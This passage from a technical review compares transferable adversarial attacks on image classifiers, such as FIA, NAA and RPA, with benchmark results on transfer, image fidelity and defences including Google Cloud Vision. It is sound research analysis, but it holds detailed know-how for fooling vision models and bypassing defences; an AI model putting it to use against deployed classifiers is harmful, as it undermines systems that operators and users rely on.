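Among the four gradient-based maps, attacks using the better-scoring maps transferred more, and integrated gradients gained 8.3 points over the plain gradient. Zhang, Feng and colleagues conclude that better maps capture features that models share.

RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes, doesn't fit the pattern. Its maps were better than the plain gradient's on average, but its attack was by far the weakest. A RISE map shows where the important regions are, but not whether their pixels should get brighter or darker. Its values are never negative, so if the attack took their sign directly, it would have shifted nearly every pixel in the same direction.

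Smoothing could explain the pattern among the other four maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients average it over darker copies. Averaging removes irregularities from a map and reduces overfitting to the surrogate, so it could improve both scores without one causing the other.

Another result from the same experiments supports this reading. Zhang, Feng and colleagues estimated gradients from the model's outputs alone, by adding random noise to the image. The estimates were crude, with a cosine similarity to the true gradient of 0.11 for 10,000 noisy copies. Restricting the noise to small blocks raised the best result to 0.39. Yet the estimated gradients gave slightly better maps than the true ones and raised attack success by 1.4 points on average. Zhang, Feng and colleagues attribute this improvement to the smoothing effect of the noise.

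The table of success rates may contain an error. The plain-gradient attack used convolutional surrogates, yet it fooled the transformer ViT-B on 81.0% of images, a higher rate than for any convolutional model. Transformers are usually the hardest targets for such attacks.

A 2025 comparison of surrogates found that the one with the least faithful Grad-CAM maps transferred best, with a success rate of 99.5%. The comparison measured faithfulness by Average Increase, which *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) defines as how often the model becomes more confident when masking hides the regions that the map marks as irrelevant. The surrogate that transferred best scored 4.4, compared with 37.4 for the original model.

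This shows that a surrogate can be excellent for transfer even when a standard method explains it poorly. An attacker who picked the surrogate with the most faithful maps would have passed over the best one. The result doesn't directly contradict the 2024 test, which compared different explanations of the same surrogates.

### Surrogates with clearer attributions

Adversarial training may make a model's attributions easier to interpret and the model itself a better surrogate. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, ran MIG on four small networks, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and tested the images on eight larger networks, also in both versions. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 adversarial images with a budget of 16/255, so lower figures mean stronger transfer:

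| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates were better against both kinds of target, by 6 points and 35 points. Comparing across a row is less reliable because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so the attack may not have caused all of the errors.

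Awad and colleagues inspected the integrated gradients of the two versions of DenseNet-121 to find the reason. In the adversarially trained version, the attributions followed whole objects more closely. They suggest that adversarially trained models learn more meaningful features, which other models share. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of example images.

Smoothness is another possible cause. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred better from surrogates with smoother loss functions, and adversarial training also tends to smooth the loss around each image. Awad and colleagues' main comparison used only MIG, so it can't show whether integrated gradients work especially well with adversarially trained surrogates.

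A more robust surrogate doesn't necessarily produce attacks that transfer better, either. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The experiment also compared defended models only with each other, so adversarial training could still help a surrogate even if further robustness adds nothing.

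The attribution method AttEXplore++ builds transferable attacks into its calculation to produce better explanations. If averaging removes the quirks of a single gradient, it makes sense that the same techniques would help with both attacks and explanations.

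## Suppressing important internal features

Averaging gradients over altered copies of an image helps pixel attacks transfer. Feature-level attacks use the same averaging at a middle layer of the network to estimate which features support the correct class, then change the image to weaken those features.

### Why attack a middle layer

Attacks on the loss tend to overfit the surrogate model. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that classifiers learn any signal that improves their accuracy, even faint noise, and that these extra signals differ between models. Early layers build basic features that carry little information about the class, and late layers process them in model-specific ways. Middle layers already separate the classes well and depend less on the model's design.

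Moving the attack to a middle layer doesn't guarantee better transfer. An older attack, NRDM, pushes all the features of a layer as far as possible from their original values, which can strengthen features that support the correct class as easily as it weakens them. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, NRDM fooled Inception v4 on 60.3% of images, compared with 41.6% for MI-FGSM. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, NRDM did worse than MI-FGSM on every model tested.

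### How FIA works

Wang, Guo and colleagues' feature importance-aware attack (FIA) gives each feature a weight. Let $u_j(x)$ be the value of feature $j$ in the chosen layer for image $x$. The attack has four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the image and set each pixel to zero with probability $p$.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to every feature in the layer.
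3. Add up the gradients and scale the result to length 1. Wang, Guo and colleagues call this the aggregate gradient.
4. Run MI-FGSM to minimise the weighted sum of the features.

In symbols, with $M_n$ as a random mask of zeros and ones and $C$ as the scaling factor,

$$w_j = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial u_j}(x \odot M_n), \qquad L(x^*) = \sum_j w_j\, u_j(x^*).$$

The attack lowers features with positive weights, which support the correct class, and raises those with negative weights. The weighted sum resembles a Grad-CAM map summed over all its cells, except that it gives each position its own weight and keeps negative values.

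By default, FIA uses 30 masks and ten attack steps. It computes the weights once, from the clean image, and runs the attack on the unmasked image.

A hypothetical example with three features illustrates the purpose of the averaging. In the target model, an animal's ear shape raises the class score, grass lowers it, and a third feature, which only the surrogate uses, has no effect.

| | Ear shape | Grass | Surrogate's quirk |
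|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient in the target model | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Surrogate, clean image | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Surrogate, mask 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 3.0 |
| Surrogate, mask 2 | 2.2 | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| Surrogate, mask 3 | 1.9 | −1.1 | −2.0 |
| Surrogate, mask 4 | 2.1 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| Surrogate, average of the four masks | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |

Suppose the attacker can move the features by an L2 distance of 1 and follows the weights. With the clean-image gradient, most of the movement goes into the quirk, and the target's class score falls by 1.34. With the averaged gradient, the score falls by 2.23, about two-thirds more.

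The example assumes that the quirk's gradient changes sign from mask to mask. The attacker needs to remove whatever varies between models, but averaging only removes differences between masked copies of one picture, so a quirk that responds the same way to every mask would keep its full weight.

### FIA's results

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested FIA on 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with a budget of 16 brightness levels. PIDIM, one of the strongest rivals, combines random resizing with a method that spreads the change over patches. These are some of the success rates in percent:

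| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | NRDM | PIDIM | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v4 | 41.6 | 60.3 | 70.5 | 83.5 |
| Inception v3 | VGG-16 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 57.7 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Inception v4 | 48.2 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 81.1 |
| VGG-16 | Inception v3 | 80.3 | 73.6 | 89.1 | 95.7 |
| VGG-16 | Inception-ResNet v2 | 74.6 | 57.1 | 84.7 | 92.3 |

FIA was only slightly less successful than MI-FGSM on the surrogate itself, at 98.3% compared with 100% on Inception v3. Every attack had its highest average success on the other ordinary models when VGG-16 was the surrogate. Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest that larger networks give the search more possible solutions, so it can more easily settle on one that works only on the surrogate.

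They also varied the number of masks from 5 to 40 and the share of hidden pixels from 10% to 50%. More masks generally helped, but the benefit levelled off, as expected from averaging. If the noise were independent from mask to mask, averaging over 30 masks would shrink it to 18% of its original size, and 40 masks would shrink it to 16%. Hiding half the pixels sharply reduced success because it destroyed the structure of the image.

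The best share of pixels to hide was 20% to 30% against ordinary models and about 10% against adversarially trained ones. In their main tests, Wang, Guo and colleagues hid 30% for ordinary targets and 10% for adversarially trained ones. These results are slightly optimistic, because a transfer attacker may not know whether the target has had adversarial training.

### NAA

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that a gradient measures importance poorly when the output has saturated, as in the flat function that motivated integrated gradients. It says FIA has this weakness because it uses the gradient at the original image, but FIA averages gradients over masked copies of the image.

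Their neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) applies integrated gradients to the features of a middle layer. Brighten the image gradually from black ($a = 0$) to its normal state ($a = 1$). The attribution of feature $j$ to the model's output $F$ is then

$$A_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_j}\cdot\frac{d u_j}{d a}\, da.$$

The first factor is how strongly the output depends on the feature at that brightness, and the second is how fast the feature is changing. The attributions of all features in a layer add up to the total change in the output.

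Computing the second factor exactly requires a separate gradient for every feature, or nearly a million per step. Zhang, Wu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the two factors have zero covariance along the path. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages:

$$A_j \approx \big(u_j(x)-u_j(x')\big)\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_j}(x_m),$$

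where $x'$ is the black image and $x_m$ are the $n$ images along the path. This takes one gradient per image.

When this assumption fails, the approximation can be far from the exact attribution. Suppose the gradient is 4 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second. If the feature rises by 0.5 in each half, the exact attribution and the approximation are both 2. If it rises by 0.1 and then by 0.9, the exact attribution is 0.4, but the approximation is still 2. Zhang, Wu and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that the layers before and after the chosen one are independent. They also suggest that it improves transfer by preventing the attack from fitting how the surrogate's early and late layers interact. They didn't compare the approximation with exact attributions.

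NAA then minimises a weighted total that treats positive and negative attributions separately:

$$\sum_{A_j \geq 0} f_p(A_j) - \gamma \sum_{A_j < 0} f_n(-A_j)$$

Lowering the first sum weakens features that support the class, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the attack gives to strengthening features that count against the class. The functions $f_p$ and $f_n$ can emphasise large or small attributions. Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried logarithms, square roots, squares and exponentials, but linear functions worked best. The best value of $\gamma$ was 1.

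With these settings, the formula simplifies to

$$\sum_j w_j\,\big(u_j(x^*) - u_j(x')\big),$$

where $w_j$ is the average gradient along the path. The black image's features are constant, so they don't affect the attack. What remains is FIA's loss with weights averaged over 30 images of increasing brightness instead of 30 masked ones. Attribution theory suggested which images to average over, but the attribution scores themselves drop out, much as they nearly do in MIG.

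In the original tests, NAA was slightly better than FIA on ordinary models and much better on adversarially trained ones. For example, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, FIA's success rate was 36.1% and NAA's was 50.5% against a version of Inception v3 trained on other models' adversarial images. FIA's settings probably explain part of that gap, because Wang, Guo and colleagues had reported 43.9% for FIA on the same pair of models.

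A later rerun supports this. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid 10% of the pixels when attacking defended models, as Wang, Guo and colleagues recommend. They measured 43.3% for FIA and 49.9% for NAA, a gap of 6.6 points, which is less than half the original gap.

### Later changes to the weights

FIA's successors mostly keep its weighted sum and change how they calculate the weights.

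The random patch attack (RPA) hides square patches of several sizes instead of single pixels. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so hiding one removes little information, while hiding a patch can remove a whole detail. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* (2022) reports that RPA improves on the best earlier attacks by an average of 2.9% on ordinary models, 4.7% on defended models and 4.6% on vision transformers.

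FMAA deals with weights that go out of date. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, point out that the image changes at every step while FIA's weights stay fixed. They recompute the weights at each step and add them to a running sum of earlier ones:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \lambda\,\beta_t + \frac{G_t}{\|G_t\|_1}$$

Here $G_t$ is the gradient with respect to the features, averaged over 30 masked copies of the current image. Success was highest with $\lambda$ between 1.0 and 1.5. FMAA's average success was about 9 points higher than FIA's with Inception v3 as the surrogate, but less than 2 points higher with VGG-16, where FIA was already close to the maximum. FMAA calculates 300 masked gradients over ten steps, compared with FIA's 30, and He and colleagues didn't compare the two methods with equal computation.

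In *DANAA*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) replace NAA's straight path from a black image with one that starts at the input image and follows the sign of the gradient, with random noise added at each step. They report an average gain over NAA of 7.1% on adversarially trained models. They describe the path as adversarial, but their step size is 0.0025 and the standard deviation of the noise is 0.25. If both are on the same scale, as the formula implies, the noise is 100 times larger than the step. The path would then consist mostly of random points near the image, which would make the method similar to SmoothGrad. Larger steps of 0.025 and 0.25, which follow the gradient more strongly, generally worked less well.

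BFA collects its weights from the intermediate images of an ordinary iterative attack. According to Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, this is meant to suppress features specific to the surrogate and strengthen those important to other models. BFA also changes FIA's loss to distinguish positive from negative contributions.

In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) change how the attack uses the weights. FIA's loss is a weighted sum, so its gradient with respect to feature $j$ is $w_j$ at every step. They conclude that such attacks are essentially equivalent to a single step in feature space. P2FA instead changes the features directly, several times, and then looks for pixels that produce them. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, BFA ranked first and P2FA second among the attacks with modified loss functions.

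Luo and colleagues' attack, SAFER, computes the weights from images altered in two ways. It replaces about a tenth of the image's blocks with blocks from a picture of another class, then mixes the image's frequency spectrum with a rotated copy of itself. The mixing is meant to disturb fine textures and edges, which masking supposedly neglects. In a preliminary test, computing the weights with noise in the high frequencies gave better transfer than plain MI-FGSM. Luo and colleagues didn't try the same noise in the low frequencies, so the test doesn't show that fine detail is especially important.

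The formulas printed for FMAA and SAFER use the gradient of the loss, whereas FIA uses the gradient of the logit. With cross-entropy, this would reverse the sign of the weights and make the attack favor the correct class, so the experiments presumably used the logit or the opposite sign.

Luo and colleagues ran four of these attacks with 30 altered copies each and Inception v3 as the surrogate. Averaging their results by type of target gives these success rates:

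| Attack | Images used to compute the weights | Four convolutional networks | Five vision transformers | Three adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | No weights | 38.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| FIA | Random pixels hidden | 76.8% | 42.2% | 36.8% |
| RPA | Random patches hidden | 80.0% | 44.6% | 38.5% |
| NAA | Darker copies | 77.3% | 46.7% | 43.4% |
| SAFER | Mixed blocks and frequencies | 82.5% | 51.0% | 44.4% |

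All four far outperform MI-FGSM and differ much less from one another. Their ranking also depends on the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, NAA did worse than FIA on every other model in the main comparison.

These papers measure success at a fixed budget of 16 levels and give no evidence that attacking features makes the perturbation less visible.

### Choosing the layer

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested attacks on layers at different depths in Inception v3 and VGG-16, and attacks on the middle layers transferred best. Zhang, Wu and colleagues confirmed this for Inception v3 and found that attacks on deep layers had the highest success on the surrogate. An attacker who chose the layer by success on the surrogate would therefore pick one whose attacks transfer poorly.

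The choice of layer doesn't have to be exact. In Luo and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, success rose with depth up to the middle of the network. Beyond the middle, it fell slightly on adversarially trained targets, and in the deepest layers it fell sharply on all targets. On the same network, FIA uses Mixed 5b and FMAA uses the earlier Conv 4a, and both transfer well. When He and colleagues attacked several layers at once, the best combinations included middle layers.

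Targeted attacks seem to use somewhat deeper layers. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* uses aggregate gradients to improve a finished targeted image. The method computes feature weights for the target class and subtracts a fifth of the weights for the original class. Ten further steps then strengthen the features whose resulting weights are positive. For ResNet-50, this method uses the last layer of the third block, while FIA and NAA use the second block of ResNet-152. Deeper features may suit targeted attacks because the attacker has to build evidence for one particular class, but the paper doesn't compare layers.

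### Masking or weighting?

Random masking might account for FIA's gain without any need to identify important features, since averaging over random transformations improves ordinary attacks too.

Wang, Guo and colleagues' ablation compares three losses on the same layer. The first changes all features without weights, the second weights them by the gradient of the clean image, and the third weights them by the aggregate gradient. The third performed best by a large margin in every case, so averaging gradients works better than using a single one. But the ablation has no version that averages over masks without weighting features, so we can't tell from it whether the weights are necessary.

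Luo and colleagues' ablation has a similar gap. Average success on seven other models was 27.0% for plain MI-FGSM, 48.6% for weights computed with mixed blocks, 60.8% with mixed frequencies and 66.1% with both. The choice of transformation makes a large difference, but the step from plain MI-FGSM to mixed blocks adds the transformation and the feature weights at once, so it doesn't separate their effects.

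A direct test would run MI-FGSM on the ordinary loss, averaged over the same 30 masked copies. The closest available comparison is with MaskBlock, which hides blocks of the image in turn and adds up the ordinary gradients. These are success rates from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Masks | Feature weights | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
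| MI-FGSM | None | No | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| MaskBlock | Blocks | No | 64.3% | 41.9% | 17.0% |
| FIA | Single pixels | Yes | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% |
| RPA | Patches | Yes | 85.8% | 76.3% | 35.9% |

Masking alone helped only a little. FIA beat MaskBlock on VGG-16 but not on the other two models, so its feature weights gave no consistent benefit here. RPA did far better than both. RPA and MaskBlock both hide whole blocks, so RPA's lead suggests that feature weights can help a great deal when the masks are suitable. But the two attacks use different masks, and RPA may average over more copies of the image.

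The weights appear to matter less in the targeted experiments in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. These experiments include ILA, an older method that pushes the features further in the direction they have already moved, without masks or importance weights. For images first made with the logit loss, average targeted success over 12 pairs of models was 21.7% without further tuning, 26.3% with ILA and 27.7% with the original aggregate-gradient method. Most of the improvement came from tuning the images on a middle layer, and the masks and weights together added only 1.4 points.

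## Two large comparisons under common rules

Most of the success rates cited so far come from papers whose authors chose the rival attacks and test settings themselves. Two benchmarks reran many of these attacks under common rules. Zhao and colleagues compared 23 attacks on both transfer and image fidelity. Wang and colleagues compared more than 100 in February 2026, but only on transfer. The feature-weighting attacks FIA and NAA are among the strongest in the older benchmark but close to the baseline in the newer one.

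### How the benchmarks work

| | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 that four convolutional networks all classified correctly | 1,000 |
| Usual surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Budget | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | 50, or 10 for momentum attacks | 10 |
| Attack that the others build on | PGD, without momentum | MI-FGSM, with momentum |
| Tested on | Four other standard models and 11 defences | Eight standard models, including the surrogate, and five defences |
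| Image fidelity | Five metrics and a user study | Not measured |

Zhao and colleagues reduced each attack to its core idea, so their FIA runs without the momentum of the published version. They chose the number of steps, image copies and network layer separately for each family of attacks. These choices can reverse the ranking of two attacks. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, VT averages the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image and succeeds on 68.6% of images. DIM, which resizes and pads the image at random, succeeds on 65.4% with its usual single copy and 76.5% with 20 copies.

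They also repeated their tests five times on sets of 1,000 images. The standard deviation of the success rates was at most 1.3 percentage points, so most of the gaps discussed below are too large to be due to chance.

The average success rates in Wang and colleagues' benchmark cover 13 models and defences, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. An attack that fooled ResNet-50 every time and nothing else would therefore still average 7.7%. The success rates also include errors that the models make on clean images.

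### Transfer and fidelity at the same budget

The next table gives some of Zhao and colleagues' results. RFA2 is an ordinary attack on a surrogate that has had mild adversarial training. CDA trains a neural network to generate the perturbation, using ResNet-152 instead of ResNet-50.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 28.1 dB | 0.714 | 0.175 |
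| MI-FGSM | 85.7% | 78.1% | 55.8% | 31.4% | 24.9 dB | 0.576 | 0.290 |
| DIM | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% | 28.0 dB | 0.713 | 0.176 |
| NAA | 96.7% | 95.3% | 85.0% | 55.0% | 26.6 dB | 0.653 | 0.207 |
| FIA | 97.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 61.8% | 26.5 dB | 0.647 | 0.225 |
| RFA2 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 63.1% | 27.1 dB | 0.720 | 0.185 |
| CDA | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 82.1% | 24.2 dB | 0.605 | 0.337 |

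FIA succeeds on the vision transformer 61.8% of the time, nearly three times PGD's rate of 21.2%. Both rates slightly overstate the attacks' effect, because the transformer already misclassifies 5.3% of the clean images. FIA also distorts the images more than PGD does, with a lower SSIM (0.647 versus 0.714) and a higher LPIPS (0.225 versus 0.175). Its PSNR is 1.6 dB lower, which means its mean squared error is about 44% larger, although both attacks have the same per-pixel limit.

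PGD also does better on the other two metrics. The average colour difference, Delta E, rises from 0.66 with PGD to 0.76 with FIA, and FID rises from 34 to 140. The FID figure probably exaggerates the visible change, since FIA damages the kind of features that FID compares.

DIM improves transfer to convolutional networks with much less loss of image fidelity than FIA. It fools DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 slightly more often than FIA does, and its PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are almost the same as PGD's. FIA does better on the harder targets, by 19 points on Inception v3 and 25 on the transformer. FIA's feature weights are therefore much more useful to an attacker who expects a transformer than to one who expects an ordinary convolutional network.

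Momentum reduces fidelity more than FIA does and improves transfer less. MI-FGSM's PSNR of 24.9 dB is close to 24.05 dB, the lowest value possible within the budget, because consistent steps push most pixels to the limit. The published version of FIA also uses momentum, so its images would probably have lower fidelity than the FIA images in this table.

### The price of better transfer is not fixed

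Across the whole benchmark, the attacks that transfer best tend to be the most visible. RFA2 is an exception. It matches FIA's transfer to within about 1.6 points on all four models and does better on all five fidelity metrics, with an SSIM of 0.720 against FIA's 0.647. It uses no feature weights or heat maps. The improvement comes from the surrogate, which was adversarially trained with a very small L2 budget of 0.1.

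RFA2's SSIM is slightly higher than PGD's, but its PSNR is 1 dB lower and its LPIPS is slightly higher, so its images aren't closer to the originals overall. Results for a related attack, RFA, suggest why RFA2 scores well on SSIM. RFA uses a surrogate with much stronger adversarial training and has the best SSIM in the benchmark, 0.751, but its PSNR is only 24.5 dB. Zhao and colleagues explain that RFA's perturbations are smooth, so they leave the structure of the image mostly intact even though they change the pixel values a lot.

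Comparing attacks at one budget also hides a choice that the attacker has. Someone with a better attack can use it to fool more models, or can reduce the budget and keep the image closer to the original. Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests at 8/255, which makes it possible to compare PGD at the full budget with other attacks at half of it:

| Attack | Budget | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 | ViT | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
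|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16/255 | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% | 28.1 dB | 0.714 | 0.175 |
| DIM | 8/255 | 91.6% | 92.6% | 46.4% | 20.7% | 33.4 dB | 0.864 | 0.062 |
| FIA | 8/255 | 84.1% | 83.8% | 58.4% | 26.2% | 31.9 dB | 0.833 | 0.086 |
| RFA2 | 8/255 | 92.9% | 86.8% | 73.1% | 41.6% | 32.0 dB | 0.858 | 0.086 |

With half the budget, FIA fools all four models more often than PGD does with the full budget, and its images are much closer to the originals by PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. FIA therefore offers a better trade-off than PGD, and it worsens fidelity only if the attacker keeps the budget the same.

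DIM does this too, except on the transformer, where it falls half a point short. RFA2 does it by the widest margin. Its lead over FIA on the transformer grows from about 1 point at the full budget to 15 points at half the budget, so the robust surrogate seems most useful when the attacker can change very little. Zhao and colleagues didn't run FIA on the robust surrogate, so their results don't show whether the two gains add up.

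### What people and classifiers can tell apart

For their user study, Zhao and colleagues attacked ten photographs with the 23 attacks and PGD. They formed 300 pairs of images for each photograph, with 276 covering every combination of two different attacks and 24 in which both images came from the same attack. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial images judged the 3,000 pairs, saying which image had the higher visual quality or that the two were similar.

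The judges rated images from generators such as CDA worst, which agrees with most of the metrics. They also found images from the same family of attacks more alike than images from different families. The study ranks the attacks against one another, but the pairs contained no unaltered photographs, so it can't show how often a person would notice something wrong. Ten photographs are also a small sample, because the visibility of noise depends so much on a picture's texture.

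Zhao and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 24 attacks had produced an image, using 400 images per attack for training and 100 for testing. It identified the correct attack for 60.4% of the test images, compared with 4.2% for guessing, and the correct attack family for 75.6%. A second classifier, given only the five labels that the fooled model ranked highest, still identified the correct attack for 18.5%.

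These labels are informative because some attacks keep producing the same few mistakes. Plain momentum attacks and attacks with image transformations spread their errors evenly over the classes. Feature-level attacks such as FIA produce more concentrated errors, often in richly textured classes such as "brain coral" or "jigsaw puzzle". Nearly all of CDA's images are classified as "harp". A defender who logs the model's predictions might therefore notice a series of such attacks even if each picture looks normal.

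### Results against defences

The table shows how often each defended model misclassified images. The first two models were adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255, half the budget allowed to the attacks. NRP and DiffPure are designed to remove the perturbation before classification. PubDef was trained on attacks from 24 public models.

| Defence | Clean images | PGD | FIA | RFA2 | RFA | CDA |
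|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 22.2% | 22.1% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 62.0% | 26.0% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 18.6% | 18.6% | 21.3% | 21.2% | 53.4% | 22.6% |
| NRP | 9.8% | 78.9% | 71.6% | 34.8% | 21.0% | 3.9% |
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 28.5% | 43.8% | 69.4% | 62.0% |
| PubDef | 4.6% | 48.7% | 92.6% | 93.9% | 62.7% | 98.1% |

The adversarially trained model misclassifies 22.2% of the clean images, so PGD's 22.1% success rate shows no increase in error. FIA, NAA and RFA2 each add about 3 points. Importance weights from an ordinary surrogate are evidently a poor guide to the features that an adversarially trained model uses.

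RFA is the exception, raising the error rate to 62%. Its surrogate was trained with the same kind of adversarial training as the target, so the attack has to damage robust features to succeed. The same surrogate is a poor choice against ordinary networks. RFA does slightly worse than PGD on DenseNet-121 and VGG-19.

FIA's 92.6% against PubDef is more impressive because PubDef is designed specifically to resist transfer attacks. However, PubDef was tested with a budget of only 4/255, so it was not meant for perturbations this large.

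The two purification methods, NRP and DiffPure, fail against different attacks. NRP was trained on smooth, low-frequency perturbations and removes CDA's so well that the model makes fewer mistakes on CDA's images than on clean ones, but it fails on PGD's fine-grained noise. DiffPure adds fine-grained noise and then removes it, which also removes most of PGD's perturbation but leaves CDA's patterns. FIA's results fall between those of CDA and PGD under both defences, so neither stops it reliably.

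Google Cloud Vision uses its own set of labels, so Zhao and colleagues counted any change in its top answer as a success. The success rate was 55% for PGD, 74% for FIA, 73% for NAA and 66% for RFA2. They tested only 100 images per attack, so each rate has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. FIA is probably better than PGD, but its lead over RFA2 may be due to chance.

The benchmark also includes three defences that shrink, shift or coarsen the input. PGD succeeded against them on 98% to 100% of images, far more than on any unseen standard model. The model behind these defences therefore seems to be ResNet-50, the surrogate itself, so these results are weak evidence about transfer.

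### The 2026 ranking

Wang and colleagues group attacks by whether they change the gradient calculation, the input image, the loss function, the surrogate or the number of surrogates, or use a generator. Most of the attention and feature attacks are in the loss function group. The next table compares the best attacks from several groups with some simpler ones. Its averages cover all 13 models and defences.

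| Attack | What it changes | ViT | Adversarially trained model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing (baseline) | 7.5% | 39.7% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 14.5% | 40.6% | 38.3% |
| NAA | Loss, with attribution-based feature weights | 19.5% | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| P2FA | Loss, with feature weights | 43.7% | 43.9% | 69.3% |
| BFA | Loss, with feature weights | 52.7% | 44.6% | about 71% |
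| LTP | Trains a generator | 53.5% | 41.1% | 75.1% |
| MEF | Gradient, seeking a flat region of the loss | 68.4% | 47.6% | 77.5% |
| DRA | Fine-tunes the surrogate | 75.3% | 70.8% | 86.4% |
| OPS | Input, with random transformations and noise | 90.6% | 60.9% | 91.2% |

The attention-guided attack ATA, which rewards changes to the surrogate's Grad-CAM map, averages about 28%, level with plain I-FGSM and 10 points below MI-FGSM. The heat map therefore adds less here than momentum does. FIA averages around 40%, only slightly more than MI-FGSM.

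BFA and P2FA also use feature weights and do far better. Explanation-guided attacks therefore vary about as widely as the other attacks up to MEF, and we can infer almost nothing about how well an attack will transfer from its use of an explanation signal. How it computes and applies the weights matters much more.

Even so, the best attack in each of four other groups beats BFA without using any explanation. The strongest, OPS, calculates gradients on many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the input. Wang and colleagues warn against directly comparing attacks from different groups, since an attacker can combine them. For example, BFA's loss might work well with OPS's transformations, but the benchmark doesn't test combinations.

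BSR, one of the input transformations, uses the idea of shared attention without computing a heat map during the attack. It cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them before each gradient calculation, which is meant to make different models' heat maps agree more closely. BSR averages 74.0%, compared with about 28% for ATA. If models share attention, training the perturbation on varied images seems to exploit this better than pushing one model's heat map away from its original state.

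The adversarially trained model again resists nearly every attack. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and NAA all score about 40% on it, which suggests that it misclassifies nearly 40% of clean images, though Wang and colleagues don't give its clean error rate. If so, BFA adds about 5 points, OPS about 20 and DRA about 30.

BFA also rarely succeeds when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In the 300-step targeted tests, its success rate averaged 4.3%, and even on ResNet-50 itself it reached the chosen label for only 24.8% of images. The logit loss averaged 14.8%. FFT, a feature-level method designed for targeted attacks, averaged 13.3%, while CFM, which mixes in features from clean images, reached 37.7%. BFA's low targeted success is not surprising, because it is built to weaken the features of the correct class, which leaves open which class takes its place.

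### Why FIA leads in one benchmark and not the other

MI-FGSM helps to separate the possible causes, because both benchmarks ran it for ten steps on a ResNet-50 with the same budget.

| Target | MI-FGSM, Zhao and colleagues | MI-FGSM, Wang and colleagues | FIA, Zhao and colleagues | FIA, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG (VGG-19 or VGG-16) | 78.1% | 57.9% | 97.1% | 71.2% |
| Inception v3 | 55.8% | 37.4% | 88.4% | 40.2% |
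| ViT | 31.4% | 14.5% | 61.8% | 12.6% |

MI-FGSM is the same attack in both benchmarks but scores 17 to 20 points lower in the newer one, so the models or images there must make transfer harder. The ResNet-50 weights may be part of the reason, since Wang and colleagues recommend a recent version trained with stronger data augmentation. FIA drops 26 points on VGG and nearly 50 on the other two models, so most of its decline on those two needs another explanation.

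One possible explanation is the number of steps. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks finish within ten steps and can get worse afterwards, while other iterative attacks need more. They ran FIA and NAA for 50 steps. In the newer benchmark, NAA ran for ten steps and fooled its own surrogate on only 84.7% of images, which suggests that it hadn't finished. But FIA got good results with ten steps in its original paper. So did RPA in the newer benchmark, where it reached 35.9% on ViT using the same loss as FIA with different masks.

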